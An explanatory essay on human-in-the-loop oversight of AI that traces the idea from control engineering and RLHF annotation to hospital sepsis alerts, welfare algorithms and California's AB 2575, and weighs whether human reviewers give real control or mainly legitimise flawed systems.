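# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI: Real Control or Cover for Unequal Power

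## What the human-in-the-loop principle says and assumes

A human in the loop is a person whose judgment is a required or available step in training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. According to the human-in-the-loop principle, these people keep AI under control by checking, correcting or approving what it produces. A doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis before treating a patient is in the loop. So is a freelance worker who rates chatbot answers for a company that will train its next model on the ratings.

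Public bodies have widely adopted the principle. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, with human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to achieve it. Data protection authorities, including those of Argentina and South Korea, sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). They write that oversight makes organisations more accountable and exposes bias, but warn that it is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

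### Where the loop comes from

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, the study of how to hold a machine or process at a chosen state. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a technician who regulates the temperature of an industrial oven. The technician reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the target temperature, adjusts the heat, and reads the thermometer again. The technician controls the temperature only if information travels from the oven to the technician and commands travel back.

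Engineers began to model a person as a component of such loops during the Second World War. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay whose history stops in the late 1980s, recounts how researchers described tank gunners and pilots with the same equations they used for machines. By about 1970, the best of these models predicted a person's responses on narrow control tasks with 95% accuracy.

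Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the next arrangement, supervisory control. It was first used in places people could not easily reach. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed its use in undersea vehicles, and in a chapter on space robots Sheridan explains that it offered a way around the signal delay that makes distant machines hard to steer by hand. A computer on the remote vehicle runs its own fast loop of sensing and acting. The human supervisor sends it goals, constraints and orders, and receives reports of progress and trouble. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes Sheridan's 1992 definition, in which the human is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes its own control loop.

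Supervisors of this kind do more than watch. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, set out Sheridan's five stages. In planning, the supervisor learns what the system can do and determines goals, constraints and strategy. In teaching, she turns the plan into instructions. She then monitors the work, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from the outcome for the next round. They also observed 19 experienced software developers working with AI coding agents, which write and run code on instruction. They ended up with seven stages, adding activities such as waiting and fixing the code by hand, but the work still began with planning.

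A developer with a coding agent therefore still has the role that Sheridan described. Many people whom organisations now call "in the loop" have only part of that role. They monitor and sometimes intervene, but someone else has done the planning. Sheridan suspected that deciding what is good might be the last job left to the human supervisor.

In everyday use, keeping someone in the loop means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act on it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people constantly confuse this information loop with a control loop. The title is their name for using the phrase to make AI products look safer than they are. They also claim that decision systems have no return path at all, so "loop" is the wrong metaphor for them. That seems too strong, because a reviewer who reverses a decision has sent a command that changes something,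 although the reviewer often isn't told what the correction did.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors' job included commenting on at least five conversations a week. The team used these comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality before exposing students to changes based on them. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, even with a redesigned screen. For most of the semester, they had plenty of information but no way to change the assistant. A study of eight tutors on one course is little evidence of how common this problem is.

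### Training and use

The people in the loop are annotators, who work in training, and reviewers, who work on systems already in use. Annotators label data or rate a model's outputs so that engineers can train or test a model on their judgments. An annotator might read two chatbot answers to a question about a leaking tap and click on the better one. Reviewers approve or overturn a system's outputs, as when a hiring manager sees a program's ranking of applicants and puts a rejected candidate back on the shortlist. Below, "overseer" refers to both annotators and reviewers.

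Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for people who take part in decisions and for people who train models, although the two affect decisions in quite different ways. The hiring manager knows which applicant she has helped, while the annotator finishes before anyone relies on the model and will probably never learn whom it affects. Even Wilson and colleagues accept that the loop metaphor fits training best, since feedback goes in, the system changes, and new outputs come back for more feedback. But they add that engineers do not design learning loops to provide oversight.

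The best-known training loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that annotators preferred. It works in four steps:

1. A company takes a language model that it has already trained on a large body of text, and generates two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Annotators read the answers and mark which they prefer, following the company's written instructions.
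3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those preferences, so that it can put a number on any answer, including answers no annotator has read.
4. The first model generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Annotators act only in the second step. After that, the reward model is used in place of their judgments, unless the company collects new ones. The company, called the requester in this role, commissions the annotation, writes the instructions and chooses which prompts the annotators see.

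### In, on and over the loop

Policy writers use prepositions to distinguish several roles for the human, but they do not agree on which preposition names which role. The definitions in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued in 2020, are typical. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts, as when a doctor consults an AI and then decides on the diagnosis. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can take over or adjust it, as when a driver changes the settings of a GPS route during the trip. A human out of the loop cannot override the system. The PDPC treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop", but other sources, such as the DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, reserve "over" for governance of the system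 as a whole.

Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop of a decision process, as what they call a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a switch, if the process produces outputs by default without her, but she could prevent, change or override an output, or alter the process itself. A simple test is whether the outputs stop when she goes home for the night, which happens only if she is a gate.

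Older scales of automation obscure the difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto, because they rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On one scale, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto and then proceeds. Sheridan's essay also lists these as neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux see the move from approval to veto as a change in the kind of role the person has, since the system now proceeds if the person does nothing. When she uses the veto, she becomes necessary for that output, though the process would have run without her.

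They also sort correction by timing. Synchronous correction happens before an output takes effect. Asynchronous correction happens afterwards and can only change later outputs, as with the tutors. In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on how the system behaves, which is closest to the governance sense of "over the loop". One driver can hold several of these positions in the same automated car. She is a gate if the car needs her confirmation to change lanes, and a switch if she can override the route it picks. Emergency braking is too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

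None of this shows that the person is good at the job. Baum and Laux use "human overseer" only for someone whom an organisation has prepared to monitor a system and put in a position to intervene and substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case without reading any of them is a gate in their sense but oversees nothing. In ordinary policy language, "human in the loop" covers both the gate and the switch, and often includes the clerk.

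### What the principle takes for granted

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the assumptions that organisations make when they have a person oversee an automated system. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and fitting intentions. The principle therefore assumes that the overseer can see the error, has the power to act on it, is free to disagree with the machine, and acts for the benefit of the people affected.

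The overseer, the person affected, and the operator (the organisation that runs the system) all have a stake in whether these assumptions hold, but their interests may differ. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop may fill, which benefit different people. For example, a dignitary role protects the standing of the person the system makes a decision about, while a "warm body" role mainly preserves somebody's job.

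To see an error, an overseer needs information, time, and enough knowledge to judge the case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well. Overseers also have limited attention, and an opinion piece at Singapore Law Watch predicts that anyone who receives hundreds of AI approval requests a day will eventually approve them without thought.

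The overseer also needs her own judgment to compare with the machine's. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary arrangements, in which the person could have reached the same judgment independently, from hybrid ones, in which she reasons using the system's representations. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case is in a complementary arrangement. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay is in a hybrid one, and if the overlay is wrong, she sees the boundaries in the wrong place. Even in complementary arrangements, overseers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

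What counts as an error depends on whom it harms. The PDPC describes Suade Labs, a firm that sells regulatory software to financial institutions. Suade tuned its model to prefer false alarms to missed cases, then learned that some users wanted the reverse. In a welfare office, a false alarm hurts the claimant, while a missed fraud hurts the operator. A reviewer whose employer trains her to look for missed fraud may catch every error that matters to the operator but overlook those that leave claimants without rent money.

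The principle assumes that the overseer can act on an error, meaning that they have both the formal authority and a control that works. The EDPS reports that many interfaces make intervention slow or unclear. The Global Privacy Assembly asks organisations to tell overseers whether they are to assess a decision, to accept, reject or modify a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many. For the affected person, timing matters most, because a correction does little good after the benefit has stopped or the job has gone to someone else. The operator gains when a correction prevents an expensive mistake but loses time on every reopened case, so it has reasons both to grant the authority and to limit it. The overseer may gain only responsibility from this authority, but the Assembly says that accountability for the decision always stays with the organisation.

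Overseers who have permission to override a system may still not feel free to disagree with it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. The Assembly therefore wants organisations to judge overseers by their diligence and not by how the decision turned out, and suggests a whistle-blowing procedure. These protections benefit overseers directly and the people affected by their decisions only indirectly. Annotators face a similar problem when a requester tests them with gold labels, which are answers fixed in advance, because an honest disagreement then looks the same as a mistake. An operator has more reason to welcome dissent if it wants to find its system's faults than if it mainly wants speed.

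The last assumption, that the overseer acts for the people affected, is the easiest to overlook. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, management set targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Those employees may not have wished anyone harm, since they were doing what the operator rewarded. The assumption is even weaker for annotators, who seldom know who will use the model and usually have only the requester's instructions as a guide to what those users need.

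The operator also decides whether to have a human in the loop at all. The PDPC advises organisations to start from their commercial objectives and weigh them against the risks, including the probability and severity of harm. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute and concluded on this basis that no person should review them. That is not very objectionable for matching taxis to passengers. But where a reviewer does exist, the operator chose to create that job and could redesign it.

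### Power over single outputs and power over the design

Suppose a welfare office uses software to look for fraud. The software flags a woman's claim because she has moved three times in a year and her declared income does not match the tax records. A caseworker opens the file, finds that she left a violent partner and that her employer reported her pay late, and cancels the flag. Because of this override, the woman receives her payment.

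The next morning the software flags another claimant with three addresses. The caseworker can cancel that flag too, but she cannot take changes of address off the list of suspicious signs or raise the score that triggers a flag. She cannot have the software search for people who receive too little. She also does not set the number of files she must close in a day.

The human in the loop has the power to change single outputs (one decision, label or answer) but not the design (the system's objectives, its categories, or the incentives under which people build and use it).

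Poland's public employment service used a similar system between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS, an algorithm used age, education, work history and other data to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Removing these obstacles would have given advisers more power over single results and helped individual job seekers, but it would not have changed the three categories or the support attached to each.

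Overseers at a higher level do not necessarily have power over a system's design either. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group reviewed the whole scheme, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

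Whether someone is a gate or a switch doesn't determine whether she has power over a system's outputs or over its design. A caseworker who must sign every benefit cut is a gate, with power over each cut but none over the rules that produced it. By contrast, in one of Baum and Laux's examples, a clinician oversees an intensive-care warning system that issues alerts without her, but she can adjust its alarm thresholds, which are a small part of its design.

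Annotators are harder to classify. Each click changes only one label, but thousands of labels together shape the reward model, whose scores affect how the finished system behaves. Annotators as a group therefore have more influence over a system's objective than the caseworker does, but the requester chooses the prompts and writes the instructions they follow.

Overseers' corrections can in principle reach the people who design the system. The Global Privacy Assembly recommends that organisations record the decisions that overseers reject and look for patterns in them. A hundred cancelled flags with "three addresses" in the file would be good evidence against the rule, but somebody with power over the design would still have to read that evidence and change the rule. Sheridan's essay makes the more direct suggestion that the people who work with such machines should take part in the decision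 to introduce them and in continuing decisions about their use.

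## The case that human oversight gives real control

Defenders of human oversight generally claim that, under certain conditions, a reviewer can control what a system does to a particular person without having designed the system or chosen its objectives. Two groups of researchers have worked out those conditions, and neither accepts that a person's presence is enough.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The flag was in effect a triage score that determined how soon she got a room and which treatment came first. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis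 catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it, starting from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help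 someone in the street, yet stay indoors because his decision process does not respond to the reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to decision processes that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different, so getting the right result once isn't enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It sorted its photographs correctly, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

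In Hart's emergency department, the test has two parts:

- If the patient could tolerate the fluids, the hospital would give them.
- If she could not, the hospital would hold them back.

The alert and the protocol fail the second part, since together they call for fluids either way. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, and a nurse who may refuse changes how that system behaves. It reached the right treatment that night because Hart kept refusing and a physician was within earshot, so it might well have failed with another nurse on another night. A rule that let any nurse hold the fluids until a physician had examined the patient would make the result depend much less on luck.

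The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from the way we trace responsibility back to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

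It matters that the same person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them are conscientious, but none satisfies the condition. The same could happen in a hospital. The vendor's engineers might know that the alert didn't account for kidney failure but regard treatment as the hospital's business, while the charge nurse felt responsible for treatment but believed that the alert did account for it. Hart came closer than either of them because he knew what the fluids could do to this patient and that he would have to answer for giving them.

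The account does not specify whose reasons the system must track. This matters a great deal for the question of power, because a system can count as under human control even when its reviewer has no control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could have meaningful control over a score that tracks its managers' wish to discharge patients early, even if every nurse on the ward disagreed with it. One can object that only patients' interests are relevant reasons here, but that is a separate moral argument, which the definition does not settle.

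### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask about the overseer herself. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that she is effective if and only if she meets the four conditions that the EDPS later adopted:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
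- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what her role requires.

On a common philosophical definition, an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Each of these four conditions is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. They don't count engineering decisions as part of oversight, so an overseer can meet all four conditions without power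 over the design.

Hart had causal power, since the fluids would not start until a nurse started them. Hospital rules can weaken this power. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not allow for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. Such a rule causes little delay and adds a second opinion if a physician answers quickly. But if no physician is free, the nurse has something close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference.

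Some software gives its users no way to override it. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, 40% of nurses in facilities with scores for predicted outcomes, complications or discharge said they could not modify those scores. The union surveyed its own members while campaigning on AI, so the percentage may not hold for other nurses, but such locked scores very likely exist. A contract can give nurses the power to override software. Lucia Hwang, editor of the union's magazine, describes contract language that lets a registered nurse make the final decision on how many hours of nursing care a patient needs, even if the software's estimate differs.

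Epistemic access was easy for Hart because he could see the catheter. He did not need to know how the algorithm worked, though a list of what it ignored would have helped him decide when to distrust it. A hospital can secure access by publishing such a list, or by having nurses record their own assessment before they see the score, so it does not anchor their judgment. It can also damage access by demanding too much review. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already at high risk and leaves them knowing less about those patients.

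Exhaustion and boredom weaken self-control, so adequate staffing helps protect it. The threat of discipline is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. A nurse who expects a reprimand for refusing can still refuse, so she has causal power. But she is less free to use it, and her reason to protect herself now competes with her reason to protect the patient. A ban on retaliation therefore supports both self-control and fitting intentions.

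Paperwork can affect intentions too. If a nurse must file a report after each override but not after each agreement, Sterz and colleagues expect her to let some bad outputs stand because she fears she could not justify rejecting them. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases would remove the difference. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflicts, such as when a hospital judges a charge nurse on both patient safety and how fast the department responds to sepsis alerts. Making the job more satisfying may also help, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), although it will not stop someone with ill intent.

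Since all four conditions are necessary, a good rule on one of them can fail if another is unmet. A contract that gives nurses the final say does little for patients if nurses have only a minute to look at each patient.

### A veto changes the outcome for one person

Hart's refusal kept the woman in Henderson from getting the fluids, and it made no difference to her who had written the sepsis rule. This is the simplest argument for human oversight, and a good one. Whoever writes a rule in advance will fail to foresee some cases, and a person on the spot can keep the rule from harming the people it does not fit.

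Critics reply that the next dialysis patient will set off the same alert, perhaps with a less confident nurse on duty. A veto may even keep a bad rule in place, since each rescue prevents a disaster that would have forced the hospital to change it. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the concern that oversight can legitimise imperfect systems. The nurse's rescue still mattered to that patient, but for these reasons counting rescues is a poor way to judge the system.

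A more damaging problem is that some outputs cannot be corrected one at a time. Many hospitals use automated acuity scores, which the *Digital Defense Toolkit*, a guide for nurses, defines as algorithmic ratings of how severe a patient's condition is. Hospitals use them to estimate how much care a patient will need and who has priority. Half of the nurses in the National Nurses United survey said their employer used such software, and 69% of those said its scores did not match their own assessments. Even if a nurse has the authority to correct her patient's score from moderate to severe, the ward has the same number of nurses that night, so the extra care must be taken from another patient.

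The argument from the veto is strong where reviewers can carry out the remedy themselves, as when a nurse withholds a drug. It is much weaker where a system allocates something scarce, because the budget and the formula limit what any override can achieve. It also depends on how often reviewers catch errors in practice, which is a question for experiments.

### Corrections carry knowledge that designers lack

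The second argument is that human overrides can affect how the system behaves later. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data that clinicians have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. If so, an override corrects a decision and also gives the designers information from someone who saw what their data left out.

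There is good evidence that nurses have such knowledge. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes CONCERN, a project whose researchers looked for warning signs in the patterns of nurses' notes instead of in the measurements themselves. Nurses tend to check on a patient and write notes more often when the patient worries them, even before they can say why. In UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason says that a randomised trial of the resulting warning system found significantly lower mortality. But the researchers built the model around nurses' knowledge rather than having nurses correct it, so the trial is better evidence that the knowledge exists than that designers learn it from overrides.

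The BioButton case comes closer to supporting the argument. In 2023 UC Davis Health began testing this chest sensor, which continuously tracks vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, the nurse with the leukaemia patient, was also a union representative, and she used the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. She and her colleagues asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts, and by her account they got few clear answers. Managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that the vital signs it measured change late in such a stroke, and that it didn't measure earlier signs such as slurred speech and trouble with balance. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were catching the sickest patients much faster, and the hospital says the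 alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

It is unclear how much the nurses' objections contributed to that decision. But the comparison was possible only because the hospital kept its existing monitoring during the test. If it had cut the nurses' own checks to save money, it would have lost the evidence that the sensor added little.

Critics reply that most corrections never reach anyone who can use them. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, says hospitals leave nurses out of decisions about AI tools "all the time", and admits he first staffed his own data science team with doctors and no nurses. Faas and colleagues conclude from their study of tutors that better screens cannot make up for the problem when an overseer's corrections have no way to change the system's behaviour. The argument still holds where someone must read the corrections and act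 on them.

### Someone can answer for the decision

A licensing board can ask a nurse to explain a decision, which it cannot do with a risk score. Sterz and colleagues treat accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and suggest that people who feel this obligation will pay closer attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that tracing is meant partly to find the responsible person after an accident, but more importantly to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent one.

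Accountability also guards against bad overrides. When California's legislature considered AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers who override AI tools, the state's hospital association objected that clinicians would escape consequences if their override harmed a patient. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that nurses and other providers would still have to follow the standard of care. Both sides agreed that clinicians should be accountable for their judgment, which seems right, since Hart could have been wrong about the kidneys.

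The best reply is that an organisation can name someone as responsible without giving them any control, so that blame falls on a person who could not have prevented the harm. Ortega describes a double bind in which health workers get the blame if they follow a mistaken output and risk retaliation if they override it. The philosophers' own definitions support this reply. If responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, an overseer who lacks any of them is not responsible, even if the organisation has named her as responsible.

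An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that having a meaningful choice affects how overseers see their own role. Participants supervised a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. These feelings do not settle who is responsible, but if accountability is supposed to make overseers attentive, it will work badly on people who do not think they could have changed anything.

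Accountability improves oversight where the overseer already has control, but it does not create that control. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can share responsibility, so a manager who bought the sepsis software, knew its weaknesses and could have switched it off would be responsible along with the nurse.

### Judges and pilots apply other people's rules

A judge who sentences someone under a statute did not write it and may dislike it. We still say she decides the case, because she determines whether the facts fit the statute and what its general words mean in an unusual situation. She should not be able to rewrite the law as she goes, because defendants in different courtrooms should face the same law. Hospitals have a similar reason not to let each nurse set her own triage priorities.

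Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of pilots, who defer by default to modern collision avoidance systems that steer aircraft away from each other in split-second emergencies. Pilots can override these systems, and there are policies on when they should, for example if the other pilot has obviously overridden the system on the other plane. A pilot's control also begins before the flight, when he has a duty to check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. For a nurse, the equivalent would be finding out before her shift what the sepsis alert ignores and how to stop the treatment it triggers.

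A critic can accept all of this and still deny that most reviewers have jobs like these. Judges apply published laws, give reasons in public, and usually cannot lose their jobs over an unwelcome ruling. The legislators who wrote the laws answer to voters. Pilots share the danger with their passengers. But a nurse may be unable to see the rule she is applying, and she works for the hospital that chose it.

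Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also borrow an example from philosophy to show how limited a choice can be. A captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Jim's decision saves lives, but the captain, who created the choice, is responsible for the situation. A reviewer who must decide which of two very sick patients gets the last bed is in a similar but much milder position.

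So a reviewer's not having written the rules is no reason to reject human oversight. But to meet the standard set by judges and pilots, the reviewer must be able to learn the rule, depart from it when there is good reason, and keep her job afterwards.

### Why unions and professional bodies ask for human review

Part of the reason is jobs. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, writes that unions see human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against job loss. Workers who keep their jobs can also lose skills, authority, and eventually pay when software takes over their judgment. A rule that only a licensed professional may make a certain decision protects all three. It may protect patients too, but workers' and patients' interests are not identical, and a union would have reason to want the rule even if the software made better decisions.

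According to Khan, the weakest bills let a business satisfy the public with a cursory review while its workers merely monitor an automated process. Unions and professional associations have therefore often backed bills that give workers the right to reject, modify or override an output. They argue that frontline workers have instincts that go beyond the data.

The nurses' demands closely match the philosophers' conditions. In its fact sheet on the bill, *A.B. 2575* (2026), the California Nurses Association asks for information about each tool's data, performance and known limits, which would improve epistemic access. It asks for a right to override tools without retaliation, which would protect causal power and self-control. It also wants to stop developers and hospitals from escaping liability merely by pointing to a health worker in the loop. According to a California Assembly committee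 analysis, the bill would have protected workers who complied with a tool as well as those who overrode it, which addresses both halves of Ortega's double bind.

Professional bodies do not all want the same rules. Physician associations opposed removing human oversight from a Utah pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, according to Scientific American. But the California Medical Association joined the hospital association in opposing AB 2575.

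On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 2575. He objected that its ban on retaliation would have a labour official decide questions of clinical standards, Azra Bihorac reports in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He also signed a law that requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for that year. The head of the state's labour federation said work remained on human oversight in health care. A California nurse in Hart's position now has a law that supports her judgment, but not the protection AB 2575 would have given her against retaliation for acting on it.

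## The case that a human reviewer can hide who decides

Critics of human review agree with its defenders that a reviewer without time, knowledge or authority controls very little. They add that she can do harm just by being there, since her presence reassures people who might otherwise have objected to the system, and she is close at hand to take the blame when it fails. In making this case they often run together three claims:

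- Reviewers often fail to catch or correct bad outputs (the failure claim).
- A reviewer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable (the reassurance claim).
- Organisations put reviewers there in order to hide who decides (the concealment claim).

The failure claim needs experiments or case records that compare reviewers' decisions with the right ones. The reassurance claim is about the reviewer's effect on other people, such as the legislators, judges and members of the public who decide whether to accept a system. To support it, one has to show that they accepted the system because of the reviewer and would otherwise have rejected it or demanded changes, but not that anyone planned this. The concealment claim is about purpose, so it requires evidence of what an organisation knew and wanted, such as internal messages, purchasing records, or proof that managers learned their reviewers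 were correcting nothing and kept advertising them. Showing that the organisation benefits isn't enough, because organisations benefit from many arrangements that nobody designed for that purpose.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues both that human oversight fails and that it reassures people. He collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or passed laws, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk assessments, which predict outcomes such as whether police will arrest a defendant again. He identified each document's central principle and found three approaches to oversight, all of which he considers flawed.

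| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the limits |
| Human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive that reserves the final decision in high-impact cases for a person | People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
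| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the measures they suggest either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

These numbers are better evidence of how the people responsible for a disputed tool defend it than of how common each approach is. All ten documents about risk assessments stress discretion, and Green chose those tools because they were controversial. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. The county's human services department said the tool would have few unintended harms, if any, because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

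Green finds two flaws in human oversight policies as a whole. He reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Because the policies assume that people can, they also make faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

He traces the second flaw to what agencies and the public each want. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect accurate and consistent decisions. The public objects that the algorithms make mistakes and apply rigid rules to people whose circumstances differ. A human reviewer seems to answer both objections by catching mistakes and making exceptions, so agencies can go ahead without changing the algorithms. Crootof and colleagues call a similar error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person.

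Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm if it is so inaccurate that it needs frequent overrides, or if it ignores something important. His argument is persuasive about inaccuracy but less so about missing facts, since even an improved sepsis rule would fail some patients whom a nurse like Adam Hart could protect.

The best evidence for the reassurance claim is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and ordered that a list of them accompany every score. It still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

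Green sees a contradiction here. If the score must not change the sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them. A score could still tip a few close cases without determining the outcome, as a character reference does, so the contradiction is weaker than he suggests. But he is right that the court relied heavily on the judge's discretion. It made that discretion a condition for allowing a tool it had doubts about, without evidence that judges could correct the tool's errors.

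Agencies can also point to the reviewer to play down an algorithm's role when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service has an algorithm that informs decisions about what help job seekers get. The service praised it as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that a person had to review. Green says this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame its staff when they don't.

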